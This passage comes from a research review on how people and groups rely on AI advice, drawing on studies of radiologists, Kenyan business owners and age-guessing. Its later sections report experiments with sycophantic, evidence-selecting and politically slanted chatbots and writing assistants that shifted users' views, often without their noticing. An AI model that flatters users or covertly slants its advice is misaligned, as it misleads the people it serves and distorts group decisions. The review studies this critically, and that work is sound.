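Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, build a general model of this mistake. The value of AI advice depends on how much it adds to what the person already knows, and the penalty depends on how badly she combines the two. Advice makes her decisions worse when the penalty exceeds the value. When person and AI share little information, access to the AI helps even people who double-count what they share. With a moderate overlap, a weak AI harms these people and only a more capable one helps. With a large overlap,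 at least one of the alternatives, deciding alone or leaving the decision to the AI, is always as good as using its advice. In this model an expert could lose more from AI advice than a novice, because she already knows more of what the AI knows.

### Experience and wrong advice in medicine

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, may be in that position, since they and the AI look at the same image. In 2023, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and colleagues reported an experiment in which radiologists assessed chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of the radiologists, but Caplin, Deming and colleagues note in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (2024) that it did not improve the radiologists' performance on average. They used its predictions but combined them incorrectly with their own judgment.

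Individual radiologists differed widely around this average. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of the participants and found that neither years of experience, nor specialising in the chest, nor previous use of AI tools reliably predicted who benefited.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed the data on all 227 radiologists and added a measure of calibration, or how closely a person's confidence matches her accuracy. Among equally well-calibrated radiologists, those who were one standard deviation less accurate without AI gained 0.7 percentage points more from using it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.5 points more. These effects are small, but so was the average gain of 0.5 points, from 90.1%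 to 90.6%. When Martin reran the analysis on a list of 140 radiologists supplied with the earlier study, both estimates were in the same direction but too imprecise to rule out chance.

Experience seems to offer some protection against wrong AI advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

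The veteran radiologists resisted the AI's errors far better, but they were still right less than half the time. If those cases were about equally hard and most of the mistaken radiologists adopted the AI's suggested rating, a large panel of veterans would usually have made the same error as the AI.

Doctors also seem to rely on AI more outside their own field. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026), primary care physicians planned treatment for 200 invented cases and could revise their plans after seeing an AI's recommendation. They left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary clinic cases, 13.5% of emergency and general hospital cases and 7.5% of specialist cases. Their adherence to medical guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% in specialist cases.

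This is the favourable pattern, but the experiment can't distinguish doctors who deferred because they felt out of their depth from doctors who recognised better advice. Plans for unfamiliar cases had more wrong with them, so even a doctor who checked each recommendation carefully would have changed those plans more often. Giving doctors a wrong recommendation on a specialist case would separate the two explanations.

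*Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance* (2024) also found that higher-ability participants adopted AI advice less often, once the analysis excluded cases where the AI confirmed their first choice. Participants who said they trusted AI in everyday life adopted the advice more often.

Patients would presumably be easier to mislead than any of these doctors. *What's the Difference?* (2026) argues that people without medical training have few ways to check a diagnosis for themselves, so they depend more on the system and are less able to notice its mistakes. This is plausible, but testing it would mean giving patients and clinicians the same wrong advice and recording what both groups thought before seeing it.

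### Knowing how good one is

Many people who are bad at a task don't know it, so they may see no reason to defer to AI advice. Caplin and colleagues tested how much this matters by showing 732 Americans 160 photographs each and asking for the probability that the person in each photograph was over 21. For half of the photographs, 493 of the participants also saw an AI's estimate. They knew that the AI did better than the average person but worse than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

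The AI raised average accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. People whose accuracy without the AI was one standard deviation below average gained 1.6 points more than average. Among people of equal ability, those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained an extra 1.4 points. People with low ability who knew it gained the most, nearly 10 points.

Such people were uncommon. About 80% of participants were overconfident when working alone, and the least able were among the worst calibrated. Average overconfidence across the whole group was 10.6 points. Caplin and colleagues estimate that AI reduced the accuracy gap between the 75th and 25th percentiles of participants by 34%, and would have reduced it by 61% if everyone had been perfectly calibrated. So when the AI is good, overconfidence keeps a group's weaker members from relying on it as much as the group would want.

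Overconfidence may also be useful to a group. In the online appendix, Caplin and colleagues separate the photographs the AI judged correctly from those it misjudged. When the AI was right, more confident people did worse than less confident people because they followed it too little. When it was wrong, they seemed to do slightly better, though this estimate is imprecise. An overconfident member can therefore make a group somewhat less accurate on most questions but still supply a useful independent vote when the AI is wrong.

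Training can improve calibration. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), people who had done a calibration exercise more often chose the more confident answer when they and the AI disagreed. Their final accuracy exceeded the AI's 75%, but better use of advice was only part of the reason, because their unaided accuracy had also risen, to 78%.

### From individual reliance to a vote

None of these experiments reports both how accurate each skill group was without AI and how often that group followed an AI that was sometimes wrong. The appendix by Caplin and colleagues comes closest, because it gives accuracy with and without the AI. We can calculate copying rates from those figures if we assume that each person either keeps their own answer or switches to the AI's, and is equally likely to switch whether their own answer is right or wrong.

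The table applies that assumption to people one standard deviation below and above average ability, both with average confidence.

| | Lower ability | Higher ability |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: correct without it | 49.9% | 56.4% |
| AI wrong: correct with it | 34.1% | 37.3% |
| AI wrong: implied copying | 32% | 34% |
| AI right: correct without it | 65.7% | 74.3% |
| AI right: correct with it | 81.9% | 85.2% |
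| AI right: implied copying | 47% | 43% |

Less able participants copied the AI slightly more often than more able ones when it was right. When it was wrong, both groups copied it about a third of the time, and the small difference between them could easily be chance. These results give no evidence that less able participants were worse at telling good advice from bad.

If a large group, half of each kind, voted on the photographs the AI gets wrong, 53.1% of votes would be correct without the AI and 35.7% with the copying rates in the table. The figure would still be 35.7% if both halves copied at the same average rate. When the AI is right, 83.5% of votes would be correct with the table's rates and 83.4% with equal rates.

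Even extremely uneven reliance on the AI would barely change this. If only the less able half copied the AI's wrong answers, at twice the average rate, 36.8% of votes would be correct, compared with 34.7% if only the more able half did. The covariance between reliance and skill is small because the two halves are almost equally good at judging the photographs the AI gets wrong.

Average copying and the difficulty of the question matter far more. When 53% of people are right on their own, the majority vote of a large group becomes wrong once about 6% of voters copy a wrong answer, and here about a third did. For a photograph that 80% of people judge correctly alone, the limit is 37.5%. At this level of reliance, the AI's errors would therefore make the majority wrong on hard photographs but not on easy ones.

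The photographs the AI misjudged were mostly not easy for people either. Working alone, people were right 53% of the time on these and 70% of the time on the others. Independent voters are therefore least accurate where the group most needs them, which was a risk identified in the earlier models. The exact figures depend on the choice of photographs, since Caplin and colleagues had removed those that nearly everyone or hardly anyone judged correctly.

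### When users have to choose among suggestions

Business advice is harder to follow than a single answer such as an age estimate, because it usually comes as a list of suggestions and someone has to decide which to act on. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues report a 2023 field experiment with 640 small-business owners in Kenya. Half got an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4 that answered questions over WhatsApp with three to five suggestions at a time. The other half got standard business training guides.

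On average, the assistant had no clear effect on revenue and profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing poorly did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those who had been doing well may have done more than 15% better. The evidence for the harm is stronger than the evidence for the benefit. After Otis and colleagues corrected for testing several outcomes, the p-value was 0.02 for the poor performers' loss and 0.09 for the strong performers' gain (a low p-value means chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference).

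Struggling and stronger business owners used the assistant about equally often, asked similar questions and received similar advice, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Real AI Divide Isn't Who Uses It Most*. But they acted on the advice differently. Struggling owners more often cut prices, offered discounts or bought advertising. Stronger owners chose ideas that suited their own business, such as adding gaming accessories to a cybercafe or arranging backup power for blackouts.

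In this experiment, measures of how much people ask for or follow advice would have missed the important difference, which was in the advice they chose. By those measures, two shopkeepers who each act on one of an assistant's five suggestions rely on it equally, even if one suggestion raises profit and the other wipes it out. The struggling owners' choices would also be a problem for a market as a whole, because if many weak businesses take the same generic advice to cut prices, they make the same mistake at the same time, whereas advice tailored to a cybercafe affects only that business.

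Performance before the experiment is an imperfect measure of judgment. A struggling business may have had tougher competitors or less money to carry out the better ideas. Otis and colleagues randomised access to the assistant, so the difference in its effects is real, but they had no control over what made some owners stronger than others.

In other workplaces, the least skilled workers gained most from using AI. *When AI performs, what remains?* (2026) describes a customer-support company where the least skilled and least experienced staff resolved 30% more issues per hour with AI help, while the most skilled worked slightly faster but with slightly lower quality. It also reports a three-month experiment with 133 patent lawyers, in which AI improved junior lawyers' drafts more than senior lawyers' drafts. When the lawyers later worked without AI, the juniors showed no average gain, and the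 benefit was concentrated among the seniors.

Otis and colleagues attribute the contrast to the type of task. Most earlier experiments gave people well-defined tasks, where an AI's suggestions tend to be all helpful or all harmful and the user's judgment matters little. A support agent with a good suggested reply only has to send it. The business owners got both good and bad suggestions, and telling them apart required the skill that the weaker owners had less of.

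The age-guessing experiment fits this account even though the AI made mistakes. The AI was so much better than most participants that always copying it would have raised their scores, and 68% of those who had its help did worse than if they had done so. When a task has a single answer and the assistant is good, weak members gain by deferring to it. They need judgment when the assistant is worse than they are, or when they have to make the choice themselves.

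### Trust and AI literacy

Skill explains only part of who follows AI advice. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students in Japan to estimate how much of a news article a human had written, then showed them an estimate from ChatGPT, fellow students or language experts. Students gave more weight to ChatGPT's estimates than to their peers'. Their prior beliefs about the source affected whether they changed their answers and by how much. Their answers improved mainly when they relied on a source that was actually good.

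Trust formed in advance can therefore raise or lower uptake regardless of how good a particular answer is. In a group, members who trust the assistant would pass on more of its correct advice and more of its errors, whatever their own skill. A survey of 319 knowledge workers, which *When AI performs, what remains?* also describes, suggests one reason. People with more confidence in generative AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while people with more confidence in themselves reported more. Confidence and critical thinking were both self-reported, so the link may partly reflect how people like to describe themselves.

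Neuroscience News' *When Using AI, Users Fall for the Dunning-Kruger Trap in Reverse* reports on two studies led by Aalto University in Finland. In the first, 246 people used AI to solve 20 logical reasoning problems from the American law school admission test. They scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their own scores by four points. People with more AI literacy were more confident and judged their performance less accurately. The second study, with 452 people, replicated the findings.

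Most participants entered a question once and accepted the reply. Normally the weakest performers on such tests overestimate themselves most, but with AI this pattern disappeared and participants at all skill levels overestimated themselves. This doesn't conflict with the result from Caplin and colleagues, who measured people's confidence in their own unaided judgment. A person can underuse AI because she overrates her own judgment, and still overrate the result when she does use it.

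The Aalto researchers did not show that AI-literate people followed more wrong answers. But AI-literate people's overconfidence could still matter in a group that relies most on them to judge when the assistant has failed. If a cooperative asked its most AI-literate member to check the assistant's estimate for the roof, it might get a confident answer from someone who had checked very little.

### Comparisons nobody has made

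These experiments mostly measured whether people were right, but the covariance term also depends on whether their errors are in the same direction. To estimate that term directly, researchers would have to record each person's initial numerical answer, the correct answer, and how far the person moved towards the advice.

Differences by country and language are also largely unknown. The participants were Danish doctors, American internet users, Kenyan business owners and Japanese students, but they did different tasks with different tools, so comparing their results gives only weak evidence about the effect of nationality. None of these experiments gave comparable people the same advice in different languages. An assistant may be less accurate in some languages, and its users might trust it less or might not notice. The Harvard Business School AI Institute points out that training data often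 represent emerging markets less well, which could make poor advice more common where businesses are least able to withstand it.

Researchers have also paid little attention to education. Wu and colleagues recruited only graduates. In the Kenyan experiment, 53% of the owners had completed college and 10% had never started. Otis and colleagues found no clear difference in the assistant's effects by gender or previous use of ChatGPT, but their main comparisons did not include schooling.

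## Experiments with sycophantic and slanted assistants

A sycophantic assistant changes its advice depending on who is asking, which complicates the question of who follows AI advice. Many researchers fear that such advice drives people further apart. The broadest test of this fear found that ordinary assistants brought people closer together, but several other experiments found clear harm from sycophancy. Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments compared sycophantic assistants with different alternatives.

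### Thirty decisions, with and without a chat

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,510 American adults ten decisions each from a set of 30. The decisions included forecasting a company's earnings, splitting money between savings and a stock-market fund, and choosing how much of $3 to send to a stranger. The tasks came from an earlier study by other economists, so Conlon and Schwardmann could not pick ones that suited a particular result.

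After reading a task, each participant said which way she leaned, for example towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". In about a third of the tasks, she then decided alone. In another third, she first chatted for about three minutes with an ordinary assistant, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 and imitated the style of ChatGPT. In the remaining tasks, she chatted with the same models, but they were also instructed to help her feel confident in her leaning. Her opening message told the assistant which way she leaned unless she edited it.

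On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary assistant raised supported the user's leaning, and this share rose to 77% with the extra instruction. The ordinary assistant also tended to agree with users and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

Conlon and Schwardmann then compared the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. When people decided alone, those who had leaned towards the higher answer ended up 1.03 standard deviations above those who had leaned towards the lower one. A chat with the ordinary assistant narrowed this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. The table shows this and other changes relative to deciding alone, in standard deviations.

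| | Ordinary assistant | Extra-sycophantic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between opposite-leaning people's choices | −0.22 | −0.03 |
| Gap in how sure they were that the higher answer was right | −0.07 | +0.12 |
| Size of errors, in tasks with a correct answer | −0.12 | −0.10 |
| Certainty of having chosen well, in the other tasks | +0.13 | +0.20 |

Added sycophancy therefore removed nearly all the convergence, without pushing people's choices further apart than if they had decided alone. People who had leaned in opposite directions chose much as they would have without AI, but each side was more confident that it was right. That could matter in a committee, where members still have to persuade one another after consulting the assistant.

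The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap in 25 of the 30 tasks, though the change was at least marginally significant in only ten. The gap widened with at least marginal significance in only one task, pricing two bags of coffee. The change in the gap did not differ reliably between moral tasks and the others, or between tasks with and without a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82% predicted that a sycophantic assistant would make choices diverge. Only 10% expected convergence as large as the experiment found. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked about sycophancy just before asking for this prediction, which may have made the respondents more pessimistic.

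When people's choices converge, the group loses diversity, and its average becomes more accurate only if individual errors shrink by more than diversity does. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, individuals made smaller errors after talking to the ordinary assistant, but Conlon and Schwardmann did not test whether the crowd estimate also improved. They recorded which way each person first leaned but not a first answer, so their data cannot be used to calculate how much weight anyone gave the advice.

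### Do people discount flattery?

An assistant that favours each user's side can still bring the sides together, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that this happens because people expect some flattery and allow for it. Suppose one member of the cooperative expects the roof to cost $120,000 and another expects $80,000. The assistant's honest estimate is $100,000, but it shifts each answer $10,000 towards the member's own figure, so the first hears $110,000 and the second hears $90,000. If both expect the shift and correct for it, both recover the honest figure. If each then gives the advice a weight of 0.4, their estimates move to $112,000 and $88,000, and the gap between them shrinks from $40,000 to $24,000.

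If they instead take the assistant's figures at face value, their estimates end up at $116,000 and $84,000. The gap still shrinks, to $32,000, because each has heard a figure less extreme than their own. Such users' estimates move apart only if the assistant's figures are more extreme than their own, which here means above $120,000 for her and below $80,000 for him.

The model can also explain the extra-sycophantic assistant's effect. Suppose the assistant shades its answers by $30,000, but the two members are used to ordinary assistants and correct for only $10,000. The corrected advice then matches each member's own estimate, so neither changes it.

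In support of this account, Conlon and Schwardmann point out that people who used AI at least weekly converged more than others after talking to the ordinary assistant, by 0.26 standard deviations compared with 0.10. Frequent users might have learned how much flattery to expect. But they also found the chats considerably more useful, so they may have given the advice more weight.

Results with the extra-sycophantic assistant help distinguish between these explanations. If frequent users were better at discounting flattery, they should have converged more than others with that assistant too. If they gave all advice more weight, they should have differed from others only where the advice led people to converge. Both groups converged by 0.03, which fits the second explanation better, but the estimates are too imprecise to be conclusive.

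Another comparison supports the idea that some users discount the assistant's flattery. People who used AI for personal advice still converged by 0.11 after talking to the extra-sycophantic assistant, while the others diverged by a statistically insignificant 0.07. Perhaps people who seek personal advice from AI get more practice at ignoring its compliments.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't assume any discounting, is that even a biased conversation contains information. Of the points the ordinary assistant raised, 38% went against the user's leaning. People converged more when the assistant raised a larger share of opposing considerations or mentioned more checkable facts. These correlations within the conversations are only suggestive.

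The experiment is also limited as evidence about the wider fear, because most participants had first seen each decision only minutes earlier, and few probably had much of their identity tied to a question like the price of coffee. The chats were also short, lasting three minutes and about nine messages in total, so they cannot confirm or refute the Bayesian model of delusional spiralling, which concerns conversations of up to 100 rounds.

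### When the assistant picks the evidence

Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, gave 557 participants a task in which all new evidence came from an AI. They told participants that a hidden rule governed sets of three numbers and showed them the example 2-4-6. Participants guessed the rule, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and received another example from the AI. They made three guesses in all.

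The rule was that all three numbers had to be even. Many people given this kind of puzzle guess a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". Someone with that guess learns nothing from the example 8-10-12, which fits it, but would learn from 2-8-14 that the guess is wrong.

| How the AI chose its examples | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot, no instructions on choosing | 5.9% | +5.4 |
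| Chosen to fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Chosen to contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

The ordinary chatbot, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, did about as badly as one instructed to confirm people's guesses. It said nothing false, since its examples could obey the rule without testing the guess. When a chatbot praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which examples to choose, 11.8% of them found the rule.

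Batista and Griffiths also work out how such examples would affect ideal Bayesian reasoners who mistake them for a fair sample. Suppose each of a thousand people considers rule A 60% likely and rule B 40% likely. About 600 name A and 400 name B, and the chatbot draws each person's examples from the rule that person named. If this continues long enough, about 600 people become almost certain of A and about 400 almost certain of B, whichever rule is true.

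The group as a whole has learned nothing, although every member feels that she has. The shares stay the same because examples honestly drawn from a person's hypothesis sometimes count against it. In the spiralling model, by contrast, a completely sycophantic chatbot pulls a group further towards its majority's belief.

This result may not contradict the convergence that Conlon and Schwardmann found, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Batista and Griffiths compared AIs with one another and had no group working alone. The 24-point difference in finding the rule is therefore between people given random evidence and people given the ordinary chatbot's examples, and doesn't show that the chatbot made people worse than they would have been without it.

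The assistants also had different roles. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants had a full description of the problem, and the assistant added arguments on both sides, while the chatbot in the number puzzle controlled what people saw. A cooperative member who asks for quotes that support her estimate is more like the people in the number puzzle, and she could gather a dozen such quotes without getting closer to the right price.

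### Approval against disapproval

People may react differently when their own conduct is in question. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 participants in total. In two of them, people imagined being in a dispute where users of an online forum had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

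After the live chats, people who had received approval rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

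Cheng and colleagues had no group without AI and no neutral chatbot, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore exist because the disapproving chatbots made people more apologetic than they would have been alone. Still, ordinary assistants seem much closer to the approving version. When Cheng and colleagues gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time on average.

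An experiment on political attitudes shows how much the choice of comparison can matter. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, ran three experiments with 3,285 people. The first had four groups, as Hedrih (2026) explains in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. Three groups talked about gun control with either an ordinary chatbot, one that validated their views, or one that challenged them. The fourth chatted about owning cats and dogs.

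*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that a validating chatbot made attitudes 2.68 percentage points more extreme and a challenging one made them 2.28 points less extreme. An experiment with only these two chatbots would have found a difference of about five points, almost half of it due to the challenging chatbot. An ordinary chatbot did not significantly increase extremity. This agrees with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that ordinary assistants do not make people's views diverge, even though many people hold firm views on politics.

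The results differ more for assistants instructed to flatter. In Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, extra sycophancy only cancelled the convergence, while in the political conversations it made people more extreme than a chat about pets did. The strength of people's existing views may explain the difference, or the validating chatbot may have been more one-sided. No experiment has tested the same assistant on both kinds of task.

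Both teams found that arguments influenced people more than compliments did. In Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, when the chatbots supplied facts, a validating one made people's attitudes more extreme than a challenging one did. Without facts, the two had similar effects on attitudes. Validation mainly made the conversation more enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann likewise found that the share of supporting arguments predicted people's choices better than flattery did. An assistant with a dry, neutral tone could therefore entrench its users' views if it selected facts to suit them.

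*Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared versions of a chatbot with different degrees of sycophancy by asking beginners to use them to find faults in machine-learning programs. The highly sycophantic version could reinforce users' misconceptions and lead them to over-rely on it. Its users performed poorly, and most did not notice the sycophancy.

People can't easily make a deliberate correction for flattery they haven't noticed, which is a problem for the idea that they discount it. Rathje and colleagues' participants even considered the validating chatbot unbiased and the challenging one highly biased. People might still discount an assistant's praise out of habit, without recognizing flattery in a particular conversation, but nobody has shown that they do.

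### Whether users want more flattery

Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated approving replies higher in quality and said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that gave them. Rathje and colleagues also found that participants preferred validating chatbots. If flattery attracts users, the most sycophantic assistants could gain the most influence.

Conlon and Schwardmann found no such preference for extra flattery. Their participants rated the extra-sycophantic assistant slightly less useful and enjoyable than the ordinary one. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it for a later task, though this difference was only marginally significant. These results are compatible if people prefer agreement to criticism but already get about as much agreement as they want.

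Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model raised more considerations for the user's leaning than against it, but the imbalance did not trend upward after 2024. Companies seem to have settled on a moderate level of sycophancy, at least for decisions like these.

The questions people choose to ask AI may limit the damage somewhat. Conlon and Schwardmann asked participants whether they would rather have an AI chat about the present task or a later one. Participants were keener to chat about complex tasks and tasks with a correct answer, and less keen to chat about moral ones. They did not favour the tasks in which AI did less to reduce disagreement. However, they were choosing between tasks in an experiment, and many people do ask chatbots about their relationships.

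### Who gets flattered and who gives in

Two people who rely equally on the same assistant can still get different amounts of correction from it if it is more sycophantic toward one of them. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models became more sycophantic as users sounded more certain. "I am convinced" drew more agreement than "I believe", which drew more than a plain statement. Questions about hobbies and social relationships drew more sycophancy than medical questions. GPT-4o, whose April 2025 update became notorious for flattery, was notably more sycophantic than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5.

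Suppose two members of the cooperative both overestimate the price of the roof by $20,000, and both give the assistant's advice a weight of 0.4. One says she is unsure, and the assistant gives her an estimate that is $4,000 too high. The other says he is convinced, and it gives him one that is $16,000 too high. Her final estimate is $13,600 too high and his is $18,400 too high. The assistant corrects the confident member less, and he may well be the one who speaks up at the meeting.

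People also differ in how much the same flattery affects them. Cheng and colleagues found that approval had stronger effects on people who saw the adviser as more objective. In one of their experiments, people with positive attitudes to AI were also more easily convinced they were in the right. Most other traits made little difference, so susceptibility doesn't seem to be limited to a small, vulnerable group.

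People who like AI may give its advice more weight, whatever the advice is. That would reconcile this result with the apparently conflicting finding that frequent AI users converged more. These people would learn more from an assistant that offers useful information from both sides, but would also become more self-righteous when it only approves of what they did.

Distrust of AI did little to protect people from the influence of sycophantic replies. Cheng and colleagues showed people identical replies, telling some that a person had written them and others that an AI had. People who thought the replies came from an AI trusted the source less and rated the replies lower, but the approval in them influenced both groups equally.

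These experiments reveal little about how susceptibility varies with skill. *Invisible Saboteurs* tested only beginners, so it cannot show whether experts would have done better. Batista and Griffiths' participants all started with the same puzzle, and none had specialist knowledge that would have helped. In a group, it matters whether the people who most need correction also get the most agreement from the assistant, but researchers have not measured both in the same people.

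Sycophancy may also affect how willing people are to ask one another for advice. In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues report five studies with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks, and conclude that sycophantic AI changes how people approach their closest relationships. If the same happened among colleagues or neighbours, heavy users might hear fewer of the objections that an assistant leaves out, but these studies did not test group decisions.

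### Assistants that push everyone the same way

A sycophantic assistant can still push all its users in the same direction. In Conlon and Schwardmann's financial tasks, the ordinary assistant lowered the answers of people leaning high by 0.17 standard deviations and those of people leaning low by 0.02. With equal numbers on each side, that would lower the average by about 0.10. In the moral tasks, where a higher answer usually meant being more generous, honest or cooperative, the extra-sycophantic assistant raised the answers of people leaning high by 0.14 and those of people leaning low by 0.06.

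Conlon and Schwardmann were not testing for such a shift, and it is not necessarily a bias. In one of the financial tasks, people estimated a tax bill, and lower estimates may have been better. But their main measure is only the gap between two sides, so it would not detect a push that moved both sides equally.

In a study published in *Science Advances* in 2026, Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked more than 2,500 people to write about contested public issues. Some had an AI writing assistant designed to suggest sentence completions that favoured one side. They later reported attitudes closer to that side than did people who wrote without the assistant. Because the comparison was with no AI, the result shows an effect of the assistant itself and not just a difference between two assistants.

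Most of the writers did not notice the slant. Warning them, before or after they wrote, that the assistant might be biased did not reduce its influence. A writing assistant can also reach people who avoid chatbots, since someone who would never ask an AI about the death penalty may still accept its suggestions when writing about it.

In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues assigned about 300 American Democrats and Republicans to a liberal, conservative or neutral chatbot. Participants used it to form opinions on fairly obscure political topics and to divide a city's budget among services such as education and public safety. Those with a slanted chatbot were more likely to adopt its side's opinions and spending priorities than those with the neutral one.

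People moved towards the chatbot's position even when its slant opposed their own party's. This was probably partly because the topics were obscure, and few people have settled views on them. Yet in Rathje and colleagues' study, a chatbot that challenged people also moderated their views on gun control, a more familiar topic, even though they considered the chatbot biased.

In Fisher and colleagues' experiments, participants who said they knew more about AI shifted somewhat less. The link was weak, and these participants may have differed from the others in many other ways, so it doesn't show that teaching people about AI would protect them. Williams-Ceci and colleagues' warnings failed, which suggests that a brief lesson, at least, would not be enough.

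### Different effects on a crowd

Suppose 1,000 people rate a proposal from 0 to 100, where 50 is neutral, with 600 in favour and 400 against. They all consult a sycophantic assistant that makes each person's rating 2.7 points more extreme, roughly the effect of Rathje and colleagues' validating chatbot. The two camps move 5.4 points further apart, but the overall average rises by only about 0.5 points, and a vote would still go 600 to 400.

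A slanted assistant of the same strength that opposed the proposal would lower the average by the full 2.7 points but leave the distance between the camps unchanged, so a measure of polarisation would not detect the shift. If 110 supporters had ratings less than 2.7 points above neutral, they would switch sides, and the proposal would lose by 490 votes to 510. If only 40% of each camp used the assistant, about 44 votes would change, and the proposal would still pass.

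These examples assume that people don't choose their assistant by its politics. Fisher and colleagues assigned the chatbots at random, but people who can choose may prefer one that agrees with them, as Rathje and colleagues' participants did. If liberals used a liberal assistant and conservatives a conservative one, the two slants would act much like sycophancy, pushing the camps apart while largely cancelling out in the average. If nearly everyone used the same assistant, few people could sort themselves this way, so its slant would reach both camps.

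## Group accuracy when members use AI: experiments and simulations

Most experiments on AI advice measure individuals, so researchers can only calculate what the results imply for groups. Fewer studies combine people's answers and measure how often the group is right. Their two main results conflict, as AI advice made groups worse in an early study and much better in a later one.

### Better individuals, worse groups

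Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2021), in *Will humans-in-the-loop become borgs?*, studied people classifying images with and without advice from an AI. The advice made individuals more accurate but also made their answers more alike. People lost some of their "unique human knowledge", meaning what they know and the AI does not. Fügener and colleagues then used the experimental data to simulate groups whose members did not communicate. Groups that had worked with AI were far less effective than groups that had not.

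An invented example with two possible labels per image shows how AI advice can make individuals more accurate but their majority vote less accurate. As in the earlier voting example, eleven independent people who are each right 70% of the time reach the right answer by majority vote 92% of the time. They then get advice from a classifier that is right on 85% of images, and each copies it half the time. Individual accuracy rises to 77.5%, but the majority's accuracy falls to 87%. On images the classifier gets wrong, each member is right only 35% of the time, so the majority is rarely right.

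Personalising the advice helped both individuals and groups in the simulations. One likely reason is that people who get different advice don't all make the same mistakes. If the classifier in the example were still right 85% of the time for each person but made its mistakes on different images for different people, the majority would be right 98% of the time.

The AI was an image classifier from that period, which supplied labels but could not discuss them. A more accurate one might have reversed the result. In the example, shared advice helps the eleven people once the classifier is right more than about 91% of the time, which is close to the group's accuracy when it votes without advice.

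### Fewer shared mistakes on lung scans

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Tool and tutor?*, found the opposite in two experiments at a teaching hospital in China with 576 medical trainees who were new to reading scans. After a lecture and a 25-minute workshop on ten cases, the trainees judged whether the growths on 30 lung scans were benign or malignant. The AI marked each growth, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. It classified 25 of the 30 scans correctly, and the trainees knew it could be wrong.

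In the first experiment, He and colleagues randomly assigned 336 trainees to receive AI help in the workshop, during the 30 diagnoses, in both, or in neither. They measured shared mistakes with a common-error score. For each scan a trainee got wrong, they counted how many of the other 83 trainees in the same condition also got it wrong, then averaged those counts. They also formed every possible committee of three within each condition and took each committee's majority vote.

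| AI help | Individuals correct | Common-error score | Score if errors fell at random | Committees correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.1 | 26.7 | 70.5% |
| Workshop only | 71.0% | 41.3 | 24.1 | 73.3% |
| Diagnosis only | 75.5% | 25.7 | 20.3 | 82.6% |
| Both | 81.3% | 21.2 | 15.5 | 88.8% |

The fourth column gives the random level, roughly calculated as 83 times the error rate. This baseline is needed because people who make fewer mistakes automatically share fewer. Without AI, the score was 76% above the random level, so trainees tended to misread the same scans. AI help during diagnosis cut the excess to 26%. AI help in the workshop alone left it at 72%, because the trainees made fewer mistakes but those mistakes were about as concentrated as before.

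The reported figures also imply that many of the shared mistakes were false alarms. Trainees without AI called about 43% of the benign growths malignant and missed about 21% of the cancers. Those with AI during diagnosis called only about 20% of the benign growths malignant but missed more cancers, about 29%. With AI help at both stages, trainees called about 21% of the benign growths malignant and missed about 17% of the cancers.

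Voting made committees only 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the average individual when members worked without AI, but 7.1 points more accurate when members had AI help during diagnosis. The committees with help during diagnosis were about as accurate as the AI, which was right on 83.3% of the scans. Committees with AI help at both stages were more accurate than the AI.

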